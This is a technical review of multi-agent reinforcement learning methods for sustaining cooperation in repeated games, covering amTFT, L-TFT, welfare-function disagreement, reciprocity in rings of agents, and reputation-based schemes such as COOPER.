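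ARCTIC still cooperated far less than it could have. Its scores of 34.1 and 45.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma correspond to each copy cooperating in about 18 and 41 percent of rounds. With x set at 1/2, two agents doing just what the belief required would have earned 50. In the Stag Hunt, limiting losses greatly reduced rewards when the partner was willing to cooperate. ARCTIC with no starting capital barely improved on mutual defection there, while two baseline agents cooperated almost perfectly.

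The trained agent kept only approximately to its loss limit. Starting with no capital, it should have lost nothing to the defector, but it lost about 0.2 points in each game. The breach is small, but a constant defector is a simple opponent, and a cleverer one might find weaknesses in the network. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which computes the best response to each candidate strategy before using that strategy and so measures its worst case directly. Roman and colleagues did not test their networks this way.

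### How far this is from Coins or Pong

Both of ARCTIC's games have one state, two actions and known payoffs, so the agent doesn't have to recognise a theft on a screen or work out which moves led to it. Roman and colleagues name two obstacles to larger games: the minimax value must be known, and there must be a clear notion of cooperation. No published version appears to have overcome these obstacles and to play a game such as Coins from learned perception.

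Estimating v would be risky because errors accumulate, as they do in amTFT's debits. If the estimate is too low, an agent that earns only the true v will credit itself with capital it hasn't earned, and may then lose that amount by cooperating with a defector. Jeary and Turrini partly avoid this problem in poker games too large to solve exactly by replacing v with the worst-case payoff of the agent's existing strategy. An agent in Coins could do the same with its defecting policy, but this would still require finding the partner that lowers that policy's payoff the most.

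An agent that learns only from its own payoffs faces a further difficulty. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider et al., 2025) gives an algorithm for zero-sum games whose expected loss stays below a constant while its winnings from a weak opponent keep growing. To guarantee doing nearly as well as the best fixed strategy, the algorithm needs a safe strategy that uses every action some of the time, as random play does in rock-paper-scissors. The paper cites an earlier proof that when the safe strategy is a single action, no algorithm can in general guarantee both this performance and a constant limit on expected loss. In ARCTIC's two games, the safe strategy is to always defect.

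Even without that obstacle, such an algorithm would not learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It compares its performance with that of the best fixed strategy against the moves the opponent actually made, and that strategy is to defect, whatever those moves were. Cooperating raises an agent's payoff only if it changes what the partner does next, so ARCTIC needs a belief about how the partner will respond.

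### Capping losses without deterring defection

An amTFT agent's threshold limits how much a partner can gain before each punishment, but it doesn't limit a constant defector's total gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, an amTFT agent with a threshold of zero and a multiplier of 2 responds to each defection by defecting for two rounds and then cooperating. Over 100 rounds with a constant defector, it cooperates 34 times and loses 8.5 points. An exact ARCTIC agent with x = 1/2 and a starting capital of 1 loses 1 point, however long the game lasts.

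But ARCTIC gives a self-interested partner much less reason to cooperate. With x = 1/2, the agent spends 0.125 of its capital in every round it cooperates, and each cooperative move by the partner adds 0.75. So a partner can cooperate in one round out of six and keep the agent cooperating at the same rate indefinitely. That partner averages 0.58 points per round, against 0.375 if it cooperated every time. The agent averages 0.25, no more than it would earn from mutual defection, and its safety guarantee still holds. Under the assumptions of amTFT's theorem, such a partner would do worse against amTFT than if it cooperated every time.

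Roman and colleagues acknowledge that a partner can push their agent into accepting less than a fair share. *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) addresses this by measuring exploitation against a "fair" value instead of the minimax value. When its algorithm finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair solution, so an opponent has no incentive to hold the algorithm below that value. The designer has to decide which division of the gains is fair.

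## When the two sides disagree about what is owed

The debts an amTFT agent records depend on what it expects a cooperative partner to do. In Coins, two agents from different designers can easily agree that each player should take only its own coins. Other games offer several arrangements that benefit both players but divide the benefit differently, so an agent may hold its partner to one that the partner never accepted.

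### Two fair players and two debts

Suppose Red and Blue can collect a large coin each round, but only if both step onto it together. It pays Red 5 points and Blue 2. Collecting it releases two small coins. The red one gives Red 2 points and costs Blue 1, and the blue one gives Blue 1 point and costs Red 2. Each player can take or leave the small coin of its own colour (Red's points come first):

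| | Blue leaves its coin | Blue takes its coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Red takes its coin** | 7, 1 | 5, 2 |
| **Red leaves its coin** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Red's designer trained it to maximise the sum of both payoffs. By that standard, Red should take its small coin, which adds 1 point to the total, and Blue should leave its own, because taking it would subtract 1. Blue's designer wanted equal payoffs, so by Blue's standard Red should leave its coin and Blue should take its own. Both standards pick efficient outcomes, since no other cell, and no alternation between cells, gives one player more without giving the other less.

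In the first round, both players take their small coins, as their own standards require. Red earns 5 points and Blue earns 2. Red calculates that Blue would have earned 1 point by leaving the blue coin, and so owes Red 1 point. Blue calculates that Red would have earned 3 points by leaving the red coin, and so owes Blue 2 points.

Suppose both agents punish any gain by staying away from the large coin, which leaves both with nothing. They use a multiplier α of 2, ignore discounting and never let an account fall below zero. Red stays away until Blue has lost more than 2 points. Under Red's standard Blue would have earned 1 point per round, so this takes three rounds. Blue stays away until Red has lost more than 4 points, which takes two rounds at 3 points per round. In the fifth round both return and take their small coins, and the cycle starts again.

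Over each four-round cycle, Red averages 1.25 points per round and Blue averages 0.5. Red would have averaged 3 by fully accepting Blue's standard, and Blue would have averaged 1 by accepting Red's.

Better estimates would prevent false alarms caused by noise but would not help here, because both agents calculate their debits correctly. A higher threshold would only delay the punishments. Theorem 1 excludes such games by assuming that cooperative policies are interchangeable.

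The conflict also depends on which agent holds which standard. If Red wanted equality and Blue wanted the largest sum, both would leave their small coins and earn 5 and 2 in every round. Each would judge that its partner had taken less than it was entitled to.

### Choosing a welfare function

A welfare function ranks outcomes by how good they are for the players together. Stastny and colleagues list four common ones. Three of them depend on how much each player gains over its disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if cooperation fails. In the game above, that payoff is zero for both players, and the four functions recommend these average payoffs:

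| Welfare function | Best outcome | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest sum | 7 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | The largest gain for whoever gains least | 3 | 3 |
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each player gains the same share of the most it could get | 4.85 | 2.08 |

The players can reach the last two outcomes by mixing the cells of the table over many rounds. Both outcomes are close to the 5 and 2 that Red and Blue earned in the first round, so the conduct that both agents punished nearly met two respectable standards.

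The functions also differ in whether they compare one player's points with the other's. If we doubled Blue's scores just by changing the units, every cell in the game would add up to 9 and a utilitarian would have no preference. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky functions would still select the same behaviour, which is an advantage when nobody knows how to compare the two players' rewards.

All four functions are impartial, meaning they don't depend on which player is which. In a symmetric game, impartial functions can select the same solution, such as tossing a coin that both players can see, but an asymmetric game may have no such solution.

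More training cannot settle a disagreement about what is owed. Garrido-Merchán describes the choice between maximising a product of gains and equalising normalised gains as "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser". He adds that the disagreement payoffs affect the answer, but designers usually leave them implicit.

### When agents with different standards met

Stastny and colleagues were concerned about companies that train agents separately and deploy them without agreeing on a standard. They call the result normative disagreement. To study it, they generalised amTFT so that a designer can train the cooperative policy on any welfare function. They used the utilitarian function, which sums the players' rewards, and an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty from that sum when the players' recent rewards differ.

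The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and two asymmetric games. The first asymmetric game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky in which two players repeatedly choose a concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. The second is a bargaining version of Coins with two kinds of coin. The players can collect one kind only by moving onto it together, which produces the largest total payoff but benefits one player more. A player can collect the other kind alone if the coin matches its colour. Agents that dislike inequality occasionally let the worse-off player collect a coin alone.

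The researchers scored each pair of agents from 0 (failed cooperation) to 1 (the best possible result), using whichever of the two welfare functions rated the outcome more highly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and ordinary Coins, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the asymmetric games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different functions did much worse.

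Agents trained with the original version of LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which has no explicit welfare function, had the same problem. In Bach or Stravinsky, different training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs failed to meet when paired.

The amTFT agents did not always treat disagreement as a debt. In Bach or Stravinsky, nobody gains by going to a concert alone, so an amTFT agent records no defection, keeps going to its preferred concert and earns nothing. In the bargaining version of Coins, a player does gain by collecting a coin alone, and amTFT agents punished partners for doing so even when those partners were following an impartial standard.

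These are the scores in that game. An agent marked "either" could switch between the two functions:

| First agent's function | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian first agent and an inequity-averse second agent scored 0.12, but the opposite pairing scored 0.92. The explanation is probably the same as in the game with Red and Blue. If the first player gains more from the shared coins, each agent in the failed pairing had a standard that favoured that agent, while each agent in the other pairing asked for less than its partner was willing to give.

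The researchers discarded some runs in Bach or Stravinsky because agents trained on the sum sometimes learned the egalitarian outcome instead. Without this selection, the agents would have been less neatly divided into two camps. The discarded runs also mean that a designer who specifies a welfare function cannot be sure the agent will follow it.

### Flexibility and its price

Stastny and colleagues address this by giving the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions, W, instead of a single one, in a version they call amTFT(W). The agent begins with one function from the set and picks again if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only what it classes as real defection. If both agents have the same two functions and pick at random, each new pick gives them an even chance of matching.

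In Bach or Stravinsky, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the bargaining version of Coins, the pair that had scored 0.12 scored 0.91 when the first agent was flexible and 0.69 when the second was.

However, a flexible agent ends up following the standard of a partner that refuses to change. In the game with Red and Blue, suppose two flexible agents settle on each standard half the time. If we ignore the rounds they spend finding a match, the designers face these average payoffs:

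| | Blue is flexible | Blue insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| **Red is flexible** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **Red insists on the sum** | 7, 1 | 1.25, 0.5 |

Each designer prefers a stubborn agent unless the other designer's agent is stubborn, in which case a flexible one is better. The agents' disagreement therefore becomes a contest between their designers to be the first to commit to a stubborn agent.

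Some of the loss is unavoidable if both agents refuse to be exploited. Suppose Blue enforces equality so well that no partner can gain by departing from it. Red can then average at most 3 points, which is what it would get by complying. If Red enforces the largest total just as well, Blue can average at most 1. Together they can therefore earn at most 4, although they would have earned at least 6 if both had followed the same standard. Stastny and colleagues derive a general limit of this kind. They also prove that, in certain repeated games, agents that punish forever can push each other down to the minimax value.

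### Punishing a different way of learning

The amTFT agents in these experiments had finished training before they met. If agents keep learning after deployment, the baseline also changes, because a cooperative partner may behave differently next week than it does today. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Riché therefore apply tit-for-tat to how a partner learns.

They distinguish the base game that the agents play, such as Coins, from a learning game played by the agents' designers. In the learning game, each designer chooses a learning algorithm and receives the long-run average reward that its agent earns. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither designer could earn more by deploying a different one. The equilibrium is welfare-optimal if it also maximises a chosen welfare function.

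Their method, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), aims at such an equilibrium. The agent trains a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and a punishment policy to minimise its partner's reward. It normally follows the current version of the cooperative policy. When it concludes that its partner isn't learning to cooperate, it switches to the punishment policy for one episode, which lasts 20 steps in the experiments.

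The agent sees its partner's actions but not the policy behind them, and learners sometimes make random moves to explore. It therefore compares two models of the partner. The cooperative model represents a partner that trains on the summed rewards by the same method as the agent, with an unknown amount of random exploration. The flexible model is a network that the agent trains to predict the partner's actions, whatever the partner's goal.

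Suppose a cooperative model predicts that a cooperative learner would by now cooperate 90 percent of the time, but the partner has cooperated in only 14 of its last 20 moves. A flexible model that puts the rate at 70 percent fits those moves better, but the partner may just have explored more than usual. To allow for this, the agent repeatedly draws 20 moves at random from the ones it observed, with repeats allowed, and compares how well the two models fit each draw. The cooperative model fits better in about one draw out of nine.

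The agent decides that its partner has defected if the cooperative model loses in more than a fraction q of the draws. Here it loses in about 89 percent of them, so an agent with q = 0.75 would punish and one with q = 0.95 would not. In practice L-TFT averages the result over several recent tests to make it more stable.

Unlike amTFT, which keeps a debt based on how much the partner gained, L-TFT measures how unlikely the partner's behaviour is under an agreed way of learning, and its punishments all have the same length. Like grim trigger, it can therefore mistake harmless differences for defection. In their June 2020 draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché report that the test could treat a Coins player as a defector for taking a different but equally short path to a coin. They reduced the problem in that draft by training policies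 to stay more random. In the later version, the test treats actions with nearly equal Q-values as equally good.

L-TFT avoids the endless exchange of punishments that two amTFT agents can get into, because an agent announces when it is punishing and its partner neither retaliates nor counts those moves as evidence of defection. The experiments did not include an agent that falsely announced a punishment so it could defect without retaliation.

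### What the L-TFT experiments found

Clifton and Riché ran L-TFT in Coins and in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Over ten runs of each pairing, two L-TFT agents with q = 0.95 learned to cooperate in both games.

The researchers built an exploiter that is given the value of q, simulates the test on itself and defects only when it predicts that it will pass. L-TFT and the exploiter also ended up cooperating in both games, probably because the exploiter came to predict that the test would detect its defections.

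L-TFT was less successful with an ordinary selfish learner. It detected and punished the defections, but its own payoffs were also low. In the June draft's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players ended up defecting. An amTFT agent, by contrast, had taught a selfish learner to cooperate in Coins. The difference may be partly due to when L-TFT punishes. It tests its partner at the end of one episode and punishes in the next, so a learner that considers only rewards within the current episode would never connect the punishment to its defection.

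A designer must also choose q, with higher values making the agent more lenient. Over 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an L-TFT agent with q = 0.95 averaged −1.41 against an exploiter prepared for that value, while the exploiter averaged −0.98. A stricter agent with q = 0.55 detected the exploitation and averaged −0.91, while the same exploiter averaged −1.81. But strictness also causes false alarms between cooperators. Two agents with q = 0.55 averaged −1.28 and −1.20 when they played each other, while two with q = 0.95 averaged −1.11 each.

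Clifton and Riché treated these averages as the payoffs of a game between two designers, only one of whom could choose an exploiter. In the game's only equilibrium, the designer limited to L-TFT uses q = 0.95 with probability 0.88 and q = 0.55 otherwise. The other designer usually uses L-TFT with q = 0.55, but uses the exploiter with probability 0.12. These probabilities are imprecise because the averages have standard errors of up to 0.1, and many of the averages differ by less than that. Every pairing eventually reached mutual cooperation, so exploitation was mainly a problem early on.

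The June draft proves that a related construction is a learning equilibrium, but only when each agent can check its partner's policy directly. The construction divides time into blocks of increasing length. In each block, an agent first learns a policy and then uses it, and a defection in one block leads to punishment throughout the next. The proof requires the estimates to improve quickly enough and learning to take up a vanishing share of the time. It also requires the players' long-run averages not to depend on where they started, an assumption Clifton and Riché call unrealistic. The proof does not cover the experiments, in which agents had to infer each other's policies.

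L-TFT requires designers to agree on more than amTFT does. They must share a welfare function and a class of learning methods, since a partner that pursues the same goal by another method could fail the test. Clifton and Riché used the sum of rewards and left open which function designers should choose. The sum is the easiest to learn, because the product of two players' totals does not split into present reward and future value as Q-learning requires. The designers must also know both players' true rewards, although each player could benefit by misreporting its own.

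### When equal rewards are the wrong target

Some methods add a fairness incentive to an agent's reward instead of tracking debt. With inequity aversion, an agent loses reward when its recent earnings are below or above those of others. With social value orientation, a designer sets a target ratio between the agent's earnings and the average of everyone else's, and the agent loses reward for missing it. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested both methods on agents that face different payoffs.

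In one example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the second prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The first prisoner can get 0, 1, 2 or 3 years, and the second can get 5, 6, 7 or 8. If the second betrays a loyal partner, it still gets 5 years and the partner gets 3, so comparing their sentences directly makes the betrayer look like the victim.

Demir and colleagues instead scale each agent's recent earnings between the lowest and highest that agent has had so far. In the example, mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both prisoners, while a betrayer scores 1 and its victim 0. They also let a designer give more influential agents a stronger fairness incentive, and they have each agent learn how others are doing only from the agents it can see, which also pass on what they know about the rest.

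In one version of Coins, a high-reward player earned 1.5 points per coin and lost 3 when the other player took one of its coins, while a low-reward player earned 0.5 and lost 1. Ordinary learners took every coin and ended up near zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but less from the high-reward player. With the corrections, both players learned to collect only their own coins.

The uncorrected incentives did more harm in Harvest, where ten agents collect apples that grow back only if some are left nearby. Agents can also fire a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps. Five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and the other five earned 0.5. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents lost so much reward for being behind that they stopped moving. Under social value orientation, they targeted the high-reward agents with the beam, which narrowed the gap in earnings. With the corrections,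 both groups collected apples and the targeting stopped.

Demir and colleagues compared the original methods only with versions that had all three changes, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of putting earnings on a common scale. They also set the strength of the fairness incentive by hand for each type of agent. In Coins with inequity aversion, it was 4 times the basic setting for the low-reward player and 12 times for the high-reward one. To choose these values, a designer would need to know in advance which agents were advantaged and by how much.

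The common scale is itself a choice about fairness. Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky function, it measures each agent against its own potential, so an agent that can earn more may keep more. A designer who thinks high-reward agents should share their advantage would still object to the result.

Morri and colleagues avoid comparing rewards, because their agent estimates its partner's payoffs from its own. Pairs of their always-cooperative agents reached the highest total payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player's payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the other's were 9, 7, −2 and −4. Both players still ranked the four outcomes in the same order. Morri and colleagues did not report testing the punishing version of their agent in games with unequal payoffs.

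In the game with Red and Blue, that method would not detect the dispute. Red gains 2 points when it takes its own small coin and loses 2 when Blue takes Blue's, so Red would assume that each coin only moves 2 points from one player to the other. Blue would make the same mistake with 1 point. If both gave their partner's estimated payoff the same weight as their own, neither would record a debt or have a reason to take its small coin rather than leave it.

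## More than two agents and help that cannot be returned directly

The schemes so far mostly concern two agents that can repay each other. Suppose instead that four agents form a ring in which A can help only B, B only C, C only D, and D only A. An agent loses 1 point by helping and gains 2 by being helped, so each agent gains a net 1 point per round if they all help.

If each agent keeps a separate account with each neighbour, the accounts never balance. After ten rounds, B has received 20 points from A and given A nothing, so B looks like a constant defector to A. A has also received 20 points from D and has no way to repay them. An agent playing tit-for-tat would stop helping its neighbour after the first round, and cooperation would collapse even though every agent had helped whenever it could.

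### Passing help around a ring

An agent in the ring could instead help its neighbour for as long as somebody else helps it. *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity* (Masuda, 2011) describes a model of this rule that Boyd and Richerson published in 1989. Every agent helps in the first round, and after that only if it received help in the previous round. If A stops helping, B stops one round later, then C, then D. A therefore receives help for three rounds without giving any before D stops helping it.

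Let w be the value today of a point next round. In a ring of N agents, where helping costs c and earns the recipient b, nobody gains by refusing to help if

w^(N − 1) > c/b

With two agents, this is the usual condition for direct reciprocity. Longer rings need more patient agents because the punishment takes longer to come round. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the requirements are:

| Agents in the ring | w must exceed |
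|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

At w = 0.7, an agent in the ring of four earns a discounted total of 3.3 points by helping and 4.4 by refusing, so it refuses. At w = 0.9, it earns 10 by helping and 5.4 by refusing.

In the model, w can also stand for the chance that an agent helps when it means to, and a longer ring has more places where an accidental failure to help can break the chain. Sigmund (2015), in *The basis of morality*, calls such cycles fragile for much the same reason, since help returns by such a roundabout route.

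Most groups aren't simple rings. Masuda calculated the required w for several kinds of network and found that triangles made little difference, even though they let help return by short routes. An agent with several helpers can't tell which of them gave less than usual, so it cuts its help to all its own recipients in proportion. Recipients that hadn't reduced their help then pass the shortage on. In these calculations, once one agent found it worthwhile to stop helping, others did too, until nobody helped.

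### Searching for cycles of help

*Towards Circular and Asymmetric Cooperation in a Multi-player Graph-based Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Le Gléau, Marjou and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version of tit-for-tat that takes the whole group into account. In the paper's game, each player chooses how much to help every other player, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed map limits how much each player can help each of the others, and the game may also cap each player's total help. The players know the map and see everyone's choices from the previous round.

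The agent limits how much help each player should receive according to how much that player has given to anyone, not just to the agent. It also limits its own giving according to how much help it has received from anyone. It then treats the map as a network of pipes, with these limits as the pipes' capacities, and uses a standard algorithm to find the largest flow that starts from the agent and returns to it. Any such flow is a set of cycles of help. The agent gives its immediate neighbours the amounts that the flow assigns to them.

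For example, suppose the four agents in the ring can each also give up to 0.5 to the agent two places along, but no agent can give more than 1 in total. In the last round, D gave only 0.6. Under plain tit-for-tat, A plans for D to receive at most 0.6. The search sends 1 from A to B and 1 from B to C. From C, it sends 0.6 through D to A and the other 0.4 directly to A. A keeps helping B fully, and if C follows the same plan, only D receives less.

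Without those shortcuts, the largest cycle is 0.6, so A cuts its help to B although B did nothing wrong. But C also cuts its help to D in the next round, because it saw what D did. In Boyd and Richerson's model, the shortage would have had to travel around the ring before it reached D. Seeing everyone's choices therefore makes punishment in a ring as quick as between two players.

### Smoothing without a debt

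The agent's limits come from a smoothed form of tit-for-tat:

a(t) = α a(t − 1) + (1 − α)[r + (1 − r) b(t − 1)]

Here a is the level of help the agent allows and b is the level it observed in the previous round. The inertia α makes the agent react gradually. The incentive r makes it aim somewhat higher than the level it observed, so cooperation can start from zero. With α = 0.6 and r = 0.7, values Le Gléau and colleagues used, a ring of these agents that starts at 0 reaches a level of 0.28 after one round, 0.81 after five and 0.96 after ten.

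This is a record of recent cooperation, not a debt. Each round the agent keeps 60 percent of its previous level, so a level from ten rounds ago contributes less than 1 percent. The closest thing to an account is r, which in one version falls when the other side gives less than the agent does and rises when it gives more. But r can't go below zero, so once it reaches zero, further defections don't lower it. A debt would keep growing, but the agent soon treats a player that has defected for 100 rounds almost exactly like one that has defected for 20.

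The falling incentive protects the agent. If we step through the formula against a constant defector, with the same settings and a starting level of 0, r reaches zero within about five rounds and the agent's help then declines toward zero. Over the whole game, the agent gives about as much help as it would in two rounds of full help. An amTFT agent resumes cooperating with a constant defector after every punishment.

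Le Gléau and colleagues tested the method in rings where each player could help the next player and the one after that. With six players, no two can help each other, and ordinary tit-for-tat failed completely. With four, players on opposite sides of the ring can trade help, so tit-for-tat reached a less rewarding form of cooperation. With three, every pair can trade help, and tit-for-tat did fairly well. The graph-based agent did best when its search prioritized long cycles over short ones, because long cycles give more players a reason to cooperate.

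However, it had trouble when several cycles were equally good. With three players, help can go around the ring in either direction. With five, each player can help its neighbour or skip one, and either way the help passes through everybody before it returns. If the agents pick different cycles, their help doesn't form a single cycle. Even agents that all cooperate to the same degree therefore need a way to settle on the same cycle.

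### The Collect game

The same team then adapted the method to a grid game called Collect, where agents have to help each other by moving instead of choosing a number. A coin earns 2 points for the player of its colour, whoever picks it up, and a player who picks up somebody else's coin loses 1 point. Picking up another player's coin therefore helps that player, unlike in Coins, where it harms them. The designer can vary who can help whom, and in the circular setting, help can only be returned through other players.

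The agent extends amTFT, which switches between a cooperative and a defecting policy. The agent instead has policies trained for different degrees of cooperation, and a detector that estimates from the players' behaviour who is cooperating with whom. The flow search uses these estimates to calculate how much the agent should help each player, and the agent follows the matching policy.

The team's experiments in this grid game supported the graph-based approach. The agent's task is harder than in the earlier game, where every player saw exactly how much everyone else had helped. In Collect, the agent has to infer this from how the others move, so the accuracy of the detector's estimates limits how well it can find cycles.

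Detecting cooperation matters more here than in a two-player game because a cycle depends on every link in it. If an agent judges each link correctly 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it judges all the links correctly 66 percent of the time in a ring of four, but only 35 percent of the time in a ring of ten. When it mistakes a defector for a cooperator, it gives help that is never returned. When it fails to recognize a cooperator, it withholds help that the player has earned, which weakens that player's reason to cooperate.

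The method also takes a lot of computation to train in large groups, because an agent needs a policy for every combination of partners it might help. Even if it can only help each partner fully or not at all, an agent in a group of n has 2^(n − 1) combinations, which is 8 in a group of four, 512 in a group of ten and over 500,000 in a group of twenty. Allowing intermediate degrees of help raises the numbers further. A designer could replace the separate policies with one network that takes the desired combination as an input, but the network would still have to learn how to behave across all the combinations. The search for cycles is not a major obstacle, because its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of players.

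### Reputations learned from reward

People in large groups seldom trace cycles of help, and instead help those who are known to help others. Sigmund describes a simple model in which players never meet the same partner twice and refuse to help anyone they know to have refused somebody else. Cooperation can last if the chance of knowing a partner's record is greater than c/b, which is one half when helping has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. Unlike the condition for a ring, this one doesn't include the number of players, but it is harder to stay informed about everybody in a large group.

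In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) built agents that learn how to judge others and how to act on those judgements. Their method, COOPER (cooperation with emergent reputation), has no built-in rule that helping is good, and the agents receive no extra reward for having a good reputation.

Each agent keeps a reputation score between −1 and 1 for every member of the group. In the gossip stage of each step, it combines its scores with those kept by its neighbours in a fixed social network. It then plays a game with a randomly chosen partner, using a policy that takes into account both the partner's reputation and its own. Afterwards it updates the partner's score based on their last two encounters.

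During training, the policy instead uses the revised numbers, so its rewards also reflect how useful the agent's judgements were. The learning algorithm passes this signal back through the policy to the network that revises the numbers, and then to the network that handles gossip. The agents thus learn to judge others in whatever way helps them choose actions that earn more reward.

Groups of ten agents played two games. In the donation game, an agent can give up 0.3 points so that its partner gains 0.5. The other game was Coins, on the usual 5×5 board with a loss of 2 for a stolen coin. In one donation experiment, a single COOPER agent played among agents that refused to help anyone whose reputation was below 0.5. All reputations started at 0, so the others would never have begun to cooperate by themselves. The COOPER agent kept helping until its reputation passed the threshold and the others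 began to help it. It then rated them more highly, and as these ratings spread, they started to help each other too.

COOPER agents that learned together from scratch cooperated about 73 percent of the time in the donation game, on a network with a few well-connected hubs. Cooperation dropped when the researchers removed gossip, and it never developed when they removed the agents' own experience, because the agents then had nothing to gossip about. In Coins, the agents did moderately better than the alternatives.

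Larger groups cooperated less. After the same number of training steps, cooperation was 40 percent with 30 agents and 34 percent with 60, even though the games were longer so that each pair still met about five times. Song and colleagues suspect that information spreads too slowly in larger groups. Two agents were on average less than two links apart in the group of ten, compared with about three in the group of 60. COOPER doesn't need a separate policy for every combination of partners, but these results don't show that it can sustain cooperation in large groups.

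The result also depended on the agents' starting reputations. Cooperation fell from 73 to 38 percent when all agents began with a perfect reputation, and to 56 percent when all began with the worst one. An agent that starts with a perfect reputation of 1 can't raise it, so early good conduct can't set it apart.

### A reputation that works like an account

In a group where every agent gossiped with every other, the agents learned a rule that looks more like keeping an account between two parties than judging character. Song and colleagues give a simplified version with two agents, A and B. A keeps a number for B, which starts at 0. A helps B when the number is above −0.3 and refuses when it is below −0.6. The number falls by about 1 each time A helps and rises by about 1 each time A refuses. B follows the same rule.

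Both agents therefore help in odd-numbered rounds and refuse in even-numbered ones, and each earns 0.2 points every two rounds. If B refuses in the first round instead, it earns 0.5 points. Its rule then makes it help in the second round, where it loses 0.3 points because A refuses. B has 0.2 points after two rounds either way, so Song and colleagues conclude that the arrangement is stable.

That conclusion assumes that B helps when its turn comes. In the simplified version, A's number for B depends only on what A did, so A helps in every second round and never punishes B for skipping a turn. If B never helps, it earns 0.5 points every two rounds instead of 0.2. The trained network also takes the partner's moves as an input, so the real agents may be harder to exploit than this version suggests.

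### Reputation in changing groups

COOPER's games have two players, and its social network never changes. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) studies games with more players, in which the network changes at every step. The agents judge one another by fixed rules and average their opinions with those of all agents within a certain distance. Each agent's reputation, again between −1 and 1, is added to its reward.

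In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 15 agents played in random groups of five. Agents without reputations learned to defect, while those with reputations cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds, however far the gossip spread. The added reward weakens this evidence because it changes the game. An agent gains 1 point per round by defecting, but falling from the best reputation to the worst lowers its reward by 2 points in every round. Once most of the others cooperate, an agent that maximises this combined reward has little incentive to defect. COOPER's agents cooperated less, but they received only the game's own rewards.

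Wu's second game was Harvest, with ten agents. An agent's reputation fell if others saw it take one of the last two apples in view or fire the beam at an agent with a good reputation, and rose if it stood next to one of those apples and left it. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation carried no penalty. By the end of training, agents averaged over 110 apples each with reputations, compared with about 50 without. They also collected the apples later in each game, which suggests they were letting the trees recover.

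### What a shared reputation leaves out

A debt between two agents records who gained, at whose expense and by how much. A reputation merges this into one number. Suppose A takes 3 points from B and then helps C and D until its reputation recovers. B may now have to treat A as a good partner, although A has repaid B nothing. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a single number may be too simple to judge complicated behaviour fairly.

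A reputation system can also treat a justified punishment as an offence. If A refuses to help a known defector, an onlooker who sees only the refusal will think less of A. Sigmund points out that agents then do best by never refusing anyone, which leaves defectors unpunished. The problem is smaller in a two-party account, because the victim knows why it is withholding help. To judge a refusal, an onlooker also needs to know the recipient's standing, which may depend on the standing of the agents that the recipient refused, and so on. Even if agents can only be "good" or "bad", there are 256 rules for judging an act by the reputations of the giver and the recipient. Only eight produce cooperation that neither constant helpers nor constant defectors can undermine.

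An agent that relies on gossip can also be misled. When Song and colleagues let agents manipulate the reputations they passed on, cooperation among ten COOPER agents fell from 73 to 47 percent. An amTFT agent can misjudge its partner if its own estimates are poor, but it doesn't depend on anyone else's honesty. Song and colleagues suggest that each agent could keep a trust score for every neighbour, based on how well that neighbour's past gossip matched later events.

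Shared reputations can also lead to excessive punishment. An amTFT agent stops punishing once its partner has lost somewhat more than it gained, but when many agents hear about the same offence, each may punish the offender separately. In Harvest, agents that shared opinions with the whole group collected the most apples and aimed the beam most accurately at agents with bad reputations, but their earnings became less equal. Wu suggests that everybody targeted an agent with a bad reputation, and it had little chance to recover. When agents shared opinions only with others nearby, they kept most of the gains without their earnings becoming less equal.

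## Reciprocators: a balance that is learned from and paid off

The Reciprocator, which Zhou and colleagues based on amTFT's debit, returns to keeping a separate account with each partner instead of using shared reputations. During training, this account changes the agent's rewards so that returning good for good or harm for harm earns extra reward, and an ordinary learning algorithm learns a policy from the changed rewards. Unlike amTFT, the Reciprocator has no threshold, punishment phase or separate defecting policy.

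The Reciprocator aims to teach its partner to cooperate. If the partner tends to receive higher rewards after helping the Reciprocator and lower rewards after harming it, a partner that learns from its own rewards will learn that cooperating earns more. The Reciprocator needs no model of how the partner learns.

### Value influence

The account records value influence, the effect of one agent's action on another agent's expected return. For agent i's influence on agent j, the definition is

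VI(i → j) = Q_j(s, a) − average of Q_j(s, a) over the actions i might have taken

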